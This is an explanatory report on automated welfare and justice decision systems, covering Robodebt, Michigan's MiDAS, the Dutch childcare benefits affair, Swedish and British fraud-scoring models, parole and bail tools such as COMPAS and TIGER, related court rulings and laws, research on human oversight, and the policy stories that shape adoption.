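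Some automated welfare systems apply rules written by officials to determine what a person owes. Others use a statistical model fitted to past cases to produce scores that determine whom staff investigate. A wrong rule can create a false debt for everyone whose circumstances it misrepresents. A poor score wastes investigators' time and subjects innocent people to questioning, but an investigator can still clear them.

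Harm from either kind of system has four possible causes. One is a bad prediction by a statistical model. The other three can occur without a model: the rule for calculating the debt may be unlawful, the agency may require claimants to prove that they owe nothing, or it may have removed the staff who would have noticed mistakes.

### What fraud and error cost

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) spent £311 billion on benefits and pensions in 2025–26. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives the department's estimates that it overpaid £6.8 billion through fraud, £2.0 billion through claimants' honest mistakes and £1.1 billion through officials' mistakes. It also estimates that claimants received £4.9 billion less than they were eligible for, so an agency that looks only for overpayments ignores about a third of the combined over- and underpayments.

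The department could prevent some overpayments without prediction. It overpaid £62 million because it failed to take account of income from other benefits, although its own records show which benefits people receive. Other overpayments may not be worth trying to eliminate. Gareth Davies, the head of the Audit Office, thinks that reducing fraud and error below 1 per cent is not feasible under the present system, which relies on claimants to report every change in their circumstances.

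An agency can't check every claim, so the usual alternative to scoring claims with a model is to check them at random. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong and staff have time to check 100. Random checks would find about 5 of the wrong claims. A model three times as good would find about 15, though about 85 people with correct claims would still have to answer questions. The agency would also need some random checks to estimate how much error the model misses.

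### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began using an automated rule, known as Robodebt, to compare the income that benefit recipients had reported with tax office records going back to 2010–11. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The department's software spread each total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

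In an invented example, a woman earns A$26,000 in half a year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. The full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$200.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$600 |
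| Benefit due on averaged earnings | – | A$200 |
| Supposed overpayment | – | A$400 |

She was entitled to every dollar she received, but averaging makes it look as if she hid her earnings and creates a debt of 13 × A$400 = A$5,200. Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert who wrote a report for the later public inquiry, explained in The Conversation that the method assumes stable earnings throughout the year. Students were particularly likely to get false debts because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

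Before Robodebt, staff investigated mismatches and could ask an employer for payslips. The new scheme left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. From July 2015 to November 2019, it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people.

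A tribunal rejected income averaging in many individual cases, but the Robodebt scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. It ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and its head, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism". She heard evidence from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

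In 2020 the government agreed to a settlement worth A$1.2 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. The broadcaster SBS reported that Holmes thought a further compensation scheme would be too complex and preferred raising benefit rates for everyone. The victims went back to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them another A$475 million.

### Michigan's fraud findings

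Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Australia by automating accusations of fraud. In 2013 it introduced the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). People accused of fraud had 30 days to contest the finding, and the state could take up to four times the disputed sum from their wages or tax refunds. Michigan Public (2016) reported that many never received notice.

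Between October 2013 and August 2015 the system produced 53,633 fraud findings. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 per cent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that this rate applied to cases the computer had decided.

The agency then reviewed about 28,000 more cases. By May 2017 it had finished 14,454 and reversed 47.5 per cent of them (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). Staff had probably played some part in most of this second group. If so, having staff involved roughly halved the error rate, but nearly half of the findings were still wrong.

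In 72 per cent of those reversals, the agency had made the same mistake as Robodebt by averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter to show that they were working while they claimed. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and then lost their job would seem to have earned $500 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the eight without work. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. A fault in importing data also meant that the system often accused people without having all the relevant information, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

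Because the agency treated MiDAS's output as a finding of fraud, it falsely accused at least 20,000 people. If it had used the system only to choose claims for checking, the 7 per cent success rate would have wasted a lot of staff time instead. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay a further $20 million to settle a class action.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

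In the Dutch affair, the tax authority, which paid childcare benefits, used a risk classification model trained on data to estimate how likely each application was to be inaccurate, and officials checked those with high scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* describes how the model used nationality as a risk factor. Low income also mattered. Households with less than €20,000 a year received 82.3 per cent of the 1,000 highest scores, according to DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*.

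The authority defended its use of income by telling reporters that income was statistically linked to wrongful applications, and that early checks would spare poor families from having to repay large sums later (DutchNews' *Tax office singled out low income households for extra fraud checks* (2021)). This argument would have been reasonable if the checks had been harmless, but officials often stopped the benefit and demanded proof of every cost.

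Small failures could then leave parents with ruinous debts. Suppose a mother receives €9,000 towards childcare costing €10,000 and has to pay the other €1,000 herself, but has proof of only €700 in payments. Officials interpreted the law as requiring her to repay all €9,000, and the highest administrative court accepted this until 2019. Her risk score did not affect the amount. Officials also wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds, according to *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023).

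The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to face checks or enforcement (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022). The model contributed to this disparity, but some of the worst cases began when a team of officials investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to all their customers.

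The compensation has also been disputed. The government counted parents as victims if the authority had stopped their benefit without sending them a letter that gave them a chance to respond. In June 2026, NL Times (2026) reported claims by unnamed sources that about 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. Earlier that year, government auditors had confirmed that records of the letters existed and were accurate.

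### Scores in Sweden and Britain

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning model to choose which claims for temporary parental allowance to investigate. In 2018 the inspectorate that supervises the agency concluded that the model failed to treat people equally. According to Lighthouse Reports, the agency rejected the finding and questioned the analysis. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* later obtained the inspectorate's data together.

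The data covered more than 6,000 people whom the model had flagged in 2017. Amnesty International USA recounts that the journalists applied six measures of fairness and found that the model disproportionately selected already marginalised groups. Sweden's data protection authority took up the case in June 2025, and the welfare agency suspended the model (Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*).

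Automated rules have a better record in Sweden. The Swedish National Audit Office (2020) examined automated decisions on parental benefit, income tax and learner driving permits. It found that automation had made agencies more efficient and improved some basic aspects of legal certainty, but that agencies rarely checked whether the decisions were correct. The same office's *Out-of-date income details in SGI decisions* (2026) found that old income data led the Social Insurance Agency to set benefits too low in about 40,000 cases a year. A fraud model would not find these errors, because the people affected are receiving too little.

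Britain's model covers a small part of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance on their first payment, and the auditors reported in 2020 that fraudsters had made about 100,000 such requests in 18 months. Since May 2022 a model has scored each request and referred the riskiest to caseworkers. The caseworkers also receive a control group of other requests, and they don't see the scores or know which requests the model referred. This gives them less opportunity for automation bias than a judge who sees a score from 1 to 6.

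The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) gives an unusually detailed test of the model's fairness. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, and their referrals were 0.58 times as likely to be correct. If the model referred 100 of 10,000 requests from the younger group and 30 of these were fraudulent, then at these ratios it would refer 280 of 10,000 requests from the older group, of which about 49 would be fraudulent. The older group would have about 231 wrong referrals, compared with 70 in the younger group.

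People without British nationality were 2.27 times as likely to be referred as British nationals, but their referrals were correct about as often, which is the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. The department treats the results for older claimants and foreign nationals as different kinds of problem. The model seems to overstate the risk for older claimants. Among foreign nationals, more than twice as many honest applicants per 10,000 have to find extra evidence, even though the referrals are equally reliable.

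In August 2026 the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain accepted the department's safeguards, after concluding from classified information that nationality was not a risk factor (IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026)). This answers the charge that the model uses nationality directly, but the higher referral rate must then come from other facts that differ between the groups. The department has promised to retrain the model. The department could not test for differences by race, sex or disability because too few of the people referred had answered its equality questions.

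A referral usually does little harm to honest applicants. The median delay was one day for people whom the model referred and a caseworker then approved. Some of them may have waited much longer, which matters to anyone who needs the advance for food or rent.

### Whether scoring finds more errors

The best evidence for scoring comes from tax. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2019) found that a fairly simple model for choosing which VAT refunds to check raised the share of checked returns with errors from 17 to 34 per cent. This brought in about €60 million a year.

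In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions reports that caseworkers confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often in requests the model rated high risk as in a random sample. It says the sample combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half of the sample had been high-risk, the ratio could hardly exceed two, so the department presumably drew the same fraction of each group. If so, the comparison with random checking is fair, as far as caseworkers' decisions are a good guide to fraud.

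*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from the department's most senior official, puts the model's savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. That is roughly £700 per request. The department does not know what the model cost, because it can't separate the figure from its other spending on data analysis. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes a researcher at the Public Law Project, a legal charity, who doubts that such small gains make the tool proportionate.

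The figure leaves out the benefit of no longer requiring every claimant to attend an appointment before the department pays an advance. The model is among the checks that replaced this requirement. The model may also deter some fraudsters. But the department has no programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances, and its estimate for 2024–25 ranges from nothing to £60 million, so nobody can tell how much fraud the model has prevented.

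Targeting can also give disappointing results. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes a much larger programme in which staff recheck existing claims selected by data-based rules. It saved an estimated £581 million from 1.15 million reviews, or about £500 per review. Yet only 20 per cent of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were wrong, compared with 24 per cent in a random sample. The department replies that the random sample counts any error above 10p, while the reviews look for larger sums. That may explain the gap, but to show the value of targeting, an agency should count errors the same way in both.

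### Which failures needed a model

The table sorts the five cases by the four possible causes of harm.

| Case | Bad prediction | Unlawful or harsh rule | Burden of proof on claimant | Staff removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No prediction | Yes, averaging over a year | Yes | Yes |
| MiDAS | No prediction | Yes, averaging over a quarter | Yes, within 30 days | Yes, until August 2015 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Unequal selection | Yes, full repayment | Yes | No |
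| Sweden | Unequal selection | Not shown | Not shown | No |
| Britain | Too many older claimants | Not shown | Limited, extra evidence | No |

Clerks with calculators could have carried out Robodebt, and some of Michigan's staff seem to have relied on averaged wages. But clerks would have worked through far fewer cases, and some would have asked for a payslip. Automation therefore made these failures much larger, even though they involved no prediction.

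In the Netherlands, the repayment rule would have ruined parents however officials had selected them. The model mainly affected which parents were selected. A lottery would have spread the harm evenly between Dutch and foreign families without reducing it much, so a fairer model could not have prevented the scandal. The unequal referrals in Sweden and Britain depend on the models, but caseworkers choosing by instinct might produce a different bias, as Amsterdam found when it tested its own staff alongside Smart Check.

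Since December 2025, DWP has had the power to make banks supply information to help check claimants' eligibility, according to Credit Connect's *DWP faces scrutiny over bank account check powers* (2026). Matching claims against bank data doesn't require a predictive model and may find errors that a model would miss. But officials could repeat Robodebt's mistake if they treat a mismatch as proof of a debt rather than a reason to ask the claimant about it.

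Reviewing a small random sample of decisions would have exposed the worst of the automated rules. If someone in Michigan had rechecked 20 of the computer's fraud findings at random in the first month, they could have expected to find about 19 of them wrong. The same check would have helped the Dutch parents less, because many of their repayment demands were correct under the law as officials and judges then understood it.

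## Reasons, appeals and human responsibility

The Dutch parents needed somebody to hear their case and correct the decision, which a more accurate risk score could not have done. Some critics go further and argue that even an accurate and fair model can be a wrong way for a state to decide, because the state owes people something besides a correct prediction. This may be a judgement of their own case, reasons they can contest, or somebody who answers for the decision.

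### A judgement of the person's own case

The first of these claims can be set out as an argument:

1. Before the state takes away someone's freedom or support, it owes them a decision based on their own conduct and circumstances.
2. Everyone with the same recorded facts gets the same risk score, whatever else is true of them.
3. A decision based only on the score is therefore about a class of people, not about the person.
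4. So the state should not decide in this way, even if the score is accurate.

Suppose two men, Marcus and Owen, come up for parole with identical records, and 42 in 100 people with that record would reoffend after release. Marcus has changed little since he was sentenced. Owen has stopped drinking and made peace with his family, but the database records neither fact. A model has to give both men a 42 per cent risk of reoffending, and a board that releases only people below 30 per cent will keep both in prison.

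Louisiana has a real case much like this. Alonzo Allen had the same TIGER rating as Calvin Alexander and a similar criminal history. Officials cancelled Alexander's parole hearing, but Allen came before the board in 2021, when the score was only one factor, ProPublica reported. The warden praised Allen's work on his addiction, and a board member asked whether TIGER might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him. Almost four years later he was sober and working as a truck driver. One success does not show that the board could usually identify such people.

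The standard reply is that human judgement generalises too. A board member who believes Owen has changed is relying on experience of other prisoners. Suppose that 20 of the 100 people have changed and 2 of them would reoffend, as would 40 of the other 80. If all 20 convince the board, and so do 10 of the others, 7 of the 30 people released will reoffend, or 23 per cent. If 40 of the others convince the board, 22 of the 60 released will reoffend, or 37 per cent, which is above the board's limit.

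This reply seems right about the third step, because any prediction about Owen draws on what other people did. But a board can consider a fact that nobody anticipated, while a model uses only a fixed set of facts. That is a good reason to let people present new facts to someone who can act on them, but not to ignore the score.

A hearing also does not guarantee that anyone will listen. ProPublica found that Louisiana's parole board freed 858 prisoners in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 and 185 in the two years after. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, partly because fewer people were eligible, but the share that ended in release also fell, from 48 to 26 per cent. At the old rate, the board would have freed about 343 people in those 714 hearings. One prisoner, Ray Soileau, had the support of his mother, whom he had attacked, and of the local assistant police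 chief. Four of the five board members voted to release him, but the fifth member's vote against release was enough to keep him in prison.

### Reasons that a person can contest

The argument about reasons is less demanding, because it allows the state to use a score if it can explain it:

1. A person facing a serious decision should have a real chance to show that it is wrong.
2. This requires reasons specific enough to check.
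3. A bare score does not provide them.
4. So the state should not rely on a score that it cannot or will not explain.

A person might want to contest a decision because the recorded facts are false, for instance if a conviction belongs to someone else, or because the rule weighs those facts badly. They might also argue that a generally sound rule does not suit an unusual case, such as a prisoner who is nearly blind and uses a wheelchair.

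Judges also often explain their decisions poorly, and the 1975 bail study suggested that the factors they name may not be the ones they follow. Daniel, the invented defendant, can see which facts added each point to his PSA score. A judge who tells him that he seems unreliable gives him much less information. The argument therefore counts against both secret models and unexplained human decisions, but hardly at all against a published points table.

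Explaining a score does not justify it. Daniel can learn that he got two points for being under 23, but he can't refute the statistics about other young defendants that produced those points.

### Someone to answer for the decision

The argument about responsibility asks for a person at the end of the process:

1. When the state wrongs someone, a person should have to explain the decision and put it right.
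2. A model cannot do this.
3. Where a model decides, the developer, the agency and the official can each blame one another.
4. So a person should make every serious decision.

The third step has some support. Levy and colleagues argue that talk of an "algorithm" distances officials from the results of their policies and helps them save face when a policy is unpopular, as in the Stanford vaccine case.

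The conclusion is harder to defend. Human decisions often go uncorrected, since a defendant whom a judge needlessly jails never gets the chance to show that jail was unnecessary. A named official can also answer for a model's threshold and errors without deciding each case, as Rutger Groot Wassink did when he stopped Amsterdam's welfare pilot, while a clerk who signs 200 computer-generated decisions a day bears very little responsibility for them. Whether a person decides each case matters less than whether somebody has the power to change the outcome and can expect to be questioned about it.

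### *State v. Loomis*

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited this rating, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. Loomis got six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

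Eric Loomis argued on appeal that he could not check COMPAS's accuracy because its formula was secret, that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence, and that the tool should not take account of sex. Wisconsin's highest court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

The judges pointed out that Loomis could check the accuracy of the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as the entry recording 12 previous arrests. He could therefore contest the facts, but not the way COMPAS weighed them. On individual sentencing, they held that a score may be one factor among many as long as it does not determine the result. They reasoned that a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women. They also noted that the alternative to the tool had often been to settle questions about treatment and supervision by intuition or standard practice.

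The court ruled that judges may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and that they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report must also carry written cautions, including that the formula is secret, that scores describe groups, and that some studies have raised questions about racial disparities.

The limits are hard to apply. The court allows judges to use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, but not to decide who goes to prison. A judge who diverts ten people for their low scores and imprisons an eleventh who scored high has arguably used the scores for both purposes. And if the other reasons must support the sentence by themselves, either the score is unnecessary or it influences the sentence in a way nobody can see. The cautions do not help much, because they warn that a score may be wrong without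 indicating by how much. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law review article, argues that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process (fair legal procedure).

### Home care cuts and the SyRI judgment

People have had more success challenging formulas that decide benefits. In Idaho, a formula based on past spending set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and many budgets fell sharply in 2011. The state at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, whose lawyers brought the case, the state had discarded about two thirds of the records it meant to use because they were unreliable. A federal judge ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) that the formula and the procedures for challenging it violated due process.

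In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care each disabled person needed. From 2016 the state used software that sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Litigation revealed that the software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, an error that patients could hardly have found on their own. A state judge blocked the system in 2018 because the agency had not properly consulted the public before adopting it. Because the ruling was about procedure, the state could still make similar cuts after consulting the public.

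The Dutch government's SyRI system linked records on matters such as work, tax, housing and benefits, and flagged people who might be committing fraud. The government kept the risk model secret and did not tell people when the system had flagged them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI for violating the right to private life. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but objected that nobody outside the government, including the court, could check how the model worked or whether it discriminated.

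### Credit scores and the right to an explanation

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Where it allows such decisions, people can usually demand human review and contest the result. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, a rejected customer might get no explanation, because the lender does not know how the score works and the agency would not count as having made a decision.

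The reasoning probably also applies to public agencies covered by the GDPR. A benefits office whose staff nearly always follow a score could not easily avoid the rule by having them sign each decision. Separate EU rules apply to police and criminal courts.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what an explanation must contain. A phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it, but telling customers how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. Daniel, for example, might be told that his score for a new arrest would have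 been 3 instead of 4 if he had been 23.

This gives people more than Loomis got. A company that claims trade secrecy has to submit the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The customer in this case seems to have received a result that did not match the one used. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that the firm's duty to explain covers any such discrepancy.

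### The law in late 2026

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. A tool like the PSA, which relies mainly on charges and convictions, would probably be legal but classed as high-risk.

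The Act also treats as high-risk many systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, creditworthiness or the risk of reoffending. Their developers will have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most such uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt might fall outside it.

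The United States has no general federal statute on automated decisions. Instructions from the White House budget office in April 2025 require federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, assess its effects and offer the people affected a way to appeal. These instructions do not bind state courts or county agencies, which use most of the bail and child protection tools.

State laws vary a good deal. Since 2019, Idaho has required pretrial risk tools to be open to public inspection, and developers cannot use trade secrecy to stop defendants from examining how their risk was calculated. Connecticut requires state agencies to list their AI systems and assess them for discrimination. Several states require a clinician to make or review insurers' denials of care. Elsewhere, people mostly depend on the constitutional right to due process, which means finding a lawyer and going to court.

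### Whether people can oversee a model

Most of these rules rely on a person to catch the model's mistakes. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, finds the same assumption in the White House's National Policy Framework for AI and in new state legislation.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, while others protect officials' discretion or demand "meaningful" human involvement. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies therefore make flawed tools look acceptable without fixing them, and let vendors and agencies shift the blame to the people assigned to oversee the tools.

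Human review can fail in practice because reviewers often have many cases and little time, as Green told the Financial Times in remarks quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Green*. Reviewers can also add more errors than they remove. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer who corrects 30 of those errors but also reverses 5 per cent of the 900 correct decisions adds 45 new errors. The total rises to 115, even though the reviewer was much more likely to change a wrong decision than a right one. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic study of overrides had a similar effect.

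The evidence is more mixed than Green's first step implies. Child protection workers in Allegheny County were less likely to follow scores that a software fault had made wrong, and a minority of bail judges did better than their model. Human review also has purposes besides accuracy, such as hearing Owen's evidence, which someone has to do even if reviewers make the average prediction slightly worse. Green is still right that an agency should not assume its reviewers catch errors until it has measured whether they do.

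Green proposes moving the main safeguard from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using the model at all and produce evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the model. Amsterdam came fairly close to this by involving outside experts and a welfare recipients' council and by publishing its reasons for stopping.

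The proposal has two difficulties. It puts the burden of proof on new tools, so biased or inaccurate human decisions can continue without review. A democratic process also may not protect unpopular people. Louisiana's elected legislature made TIGER binding, and the parole board's director, Francis Abbott, defended the changes as "the will of the citizens of Louisiana". Prisoners there needed a right to be heard that did not depend on the majority's approval.

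### Published tables and secret formulas

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that institutions should use models people can understand from the start, instead of the common practice of adding a second program to explain a complicated model. She says such explanations can misrepresent the original model, since an explanation that matched it in every case would make the original unnecessary.

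Rudin's main example is a set of three rules that predicts rearrest in Broward County about as accurately as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Anyone can understand these rules and object that the first one treats young men as likely offenders whatever their record.

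Secrecy also makes simple mistakes harder to correct. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York with a very good record, was refused parole after his COMPAS report included a wrong answer about his conduct in prison. He found the error but could not show how much it had raised his score, because the weights were secret. If the score had come from a published points table, he could have recalculated it himself.

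COMPAS is kept secret for commercial reasons, and it may not be especially complicated. The *AI User Decision Framework* (2026), guidance from an American think tank called the Council on Criminal Justice, has five questions about a system's complexity that help to separate the problem of complexity from that of secrecy. The table applies them to three kinds of tool.

| Question | PSA | COMPAS | Language model giving an opinion on a case file |
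|---|---|---|---|
| Can users trace each step? | Yes | No, the formula is secret | No |
| Does the same input always give the same output? | Yes | Presumably | Not always |
| Does it use only structured data? | Yes | Largely | No |
| Can an agency fully test it before use? | Partly, local rates may differ | Partly | Hardly |
| Is its logic fixed? | Yes | Until the vendor changes it | Until the provider changes it |

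A contract that required disclosure would solve most of COMPAS's problems on this list, but it would do little to solve the language model's. Rudin's claim that simple models lose no accuracy is best supported for short, structured records. An agency that wants to use case notes or scans may have to choose between accuracy and explanation.

Publishing a formula does not make it a good basis for a decision. If Louisiana published every weight in TIGER, Alexander could confirm that his old parole violation counted heavily against him, but he still could not get a hearing.

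### A framework for deciding

The Council's framework applies several of these arguments. An agency first checks whether a tool has any of six features that should rule it out unless the agency can remove them. These include deciding about someone's liberty without the possibility of substantial human review, and impairing the right to contest a decision. The agency then rates both the tool's risk and its opportunity (the likely benefit) as low or substantial.

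| | Substantial opportunity | Low opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial risk | Implement carefully, with extra safeguards | Generally avoid |
| Low risk | Deploy with standard safeguards | Weigh costs and benefits first |

The extra safeguards include independent testing, a way for people to learn how AI influenced a decision and to challenge it, and a full reassessment every year. The Council on Criminal Justice also defines meaningful oversight more strictly than most laws do. Under its definition, reviewers need information, training, enough time and the authority to override the AI, and they must record and answer for their decisions.

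Louisiana's use of TIGER would fail the initial screening, because the board is not allowed to hear a prisoner with a moderate rating. The PSA in Dane County would pass, since a judge makes the decision, but would count as substantial risk because it influences bail. Its opportunity looks low because the randomised trial found no detectable improvement in judges' decisions, so the county should generally avoid it. A supporter could answer that the trial was too small to exclude a modest benefit. Under the framework, the supporter would have to show that benefit, because uncertain improvement counts as low opportunity.

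It also says agencies should compare a tool with current practice and with the best other use of the same money. The comparison with current practice takes into account the faults of human judgement. The initial screening makes no such comparison, so a tool that removed the right to appeal would fail even if it made far fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced. Some practitioners would rule out more uses. Sara Friedman of the Council of State Governments Justice Center told the Center for Justice Innovation that a system which deprives people of liberty should not use AI to do it.

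*Critical Case Studies* (Roberts, 2026) introduces three worked examples that the Council's task force published in September 2026. They cover software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio, public defenders' use of general-purpose AI, and tools that classify prisoners. Each applies the framework to a hypothetical case without endorsing or rejecting a product, because the same technology can raise different questions depending on who uses it and for what. The prison example is the closest to Louisiana's use of TIGER.

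Hypothetical cases can show an agency how to reason, but not whether agencies that follow the framework make better decisions. Many agencies may struggle to follow it. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* warns that vendors sell directly to practitioners, most of whom lack the time and expertise to evaluate a tool independently. A small county would need a lawyer, a technical expert and community representatives just to assess one high-risk product, and the Council does not say who should provide them.

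## How stories about AI affect whether governments adopt these systems

Under the Council's framework, agencies should judge a tool by its test results, but many decide whether to adopt it before they have any. Judicial officers in Dane County could see the PSA in every assessed case four years before the county heard the results of its own trial. Without results, officials and voters have to rely on stories about what a tool is, whom it will help and who caused the present problems.

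A policy narrative is an account of a public issue that includes a problem, a cause, a hero or culprit, and a remedy. People often claim that narratives affect decisions, implementation, regulation and evaluation, as Shanahan, Jones and colleagues (2018) note, but whether they do is an empirical question.

A narrative can be true, but it goes beyond the evidence it is based on. For example, judges in the same jurisdiction release very different shares of their defendants. The narrative "Arbitrary judges fill the jails, and an objective tool will empty them" starts from that fact, but the fact does not show that arbitrary judges are the reason jails are full or that a tool would empty them.

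### Five recurring stories

| Story | Problem | Culprit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective machine | Officials treat similar people differently | Biased or inconsistent officials | Let a model advise or decide |
| Efficiency under austerity | Staff have too many cases | Fraud, waste and paperwork | Use scores to direct staff time |
| The national race | Other countries are moving faster | Cautious officials, old systems | Adopt AI quickly |
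| The racist algorithm | Black people get worse scores | The model and its maker | Stop using it |
| The useless product | Agencies buy tools that barely predict | Vendors and credulous buyers | Cancel the contract |

*Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) identifies big technology companies, popular media and science fiction authors as the main tellers of stories about AI. Stories about risk scores more often come from foundations, government departments, journalists and civil rights groups.

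Reformers and agencies tell a story in which statistical models are objective. The best evidence for it is the New York bail simulation and Amsterdam's finding that its own caseworkers were biased. But no court uses the model from the New York simulation, and "objective" often means only that people with the same recorded facts get the same score.

Finance ministries, councils and vendors say these systems make government more efficient, and the evidence for this varies by system. It is strong for the Dutch model that checks VAT refunds and weak for Britain's model for benefit advances.

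National leaders and technology companies describe AI development as a race. Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* lists economic, geopolitical and ethical arguments as the three most prominent in American AI policy. People connect a points table for scoring welfare claims with the race only when somebody calls the table AI. The competition to develop AI is real, but it has almost no bearing on whether a county should score its claims.

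*Machine Bias*, by Angwin and colleagues, is the best-known story about a racist algorithm. It opens with Brisha Borden, who was running late to collect her god-sister from school when she picked up a bicycle and scooter worth $80 together. The scene presents her as a sympathetic victim and the software as the culprit. The evidence comes from an analysis of thousands of other defendants, which found a real difference in false positive rates between Black and white defendants. The story leaves out that much of this difference follows from unequal rates of rearrest.

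Some computer scientists tell a story about AI products that cannot do what their sellers promise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor popularised the phrase "AI snake oil" for such products. The results of the Fragile Families Challenge and the poor performance of the first version of Epic's sepsis model support this story. However, a model that predicts poorly may still predict better than the official it would advise.

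### Do stories move legislators?

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the most direct experiment on AI policy. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators, each of whom received one of six messages at random. The messages contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only background on the think tank, and they emphasised either technological competition or ethics. One story was about rivalry with China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

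The researchers measured which legislators clicked on the links and which registered for or attended a webinar. Their article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that engagement was 34 per cent higher with a story, and 28 per cent higher with expert information, than with background alone. They conclude that stories were as effective as expertise, which surprised them because AI is so technical. Ethical messages did as well as economic ones, regardless of the legislator's party.

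These percentages are relative increases, so the absolute effect could be small. Suppose each kind of content went to 2,400 offices, and 5 per cent of those that got only background engaged with it. That would be 120 offices, compared with about 161 for a story and 154 for expert information. The difference of seven offices between the story and the expert information could easily be due to chance, and more than nine in ten offices in every group would have ignored the email.

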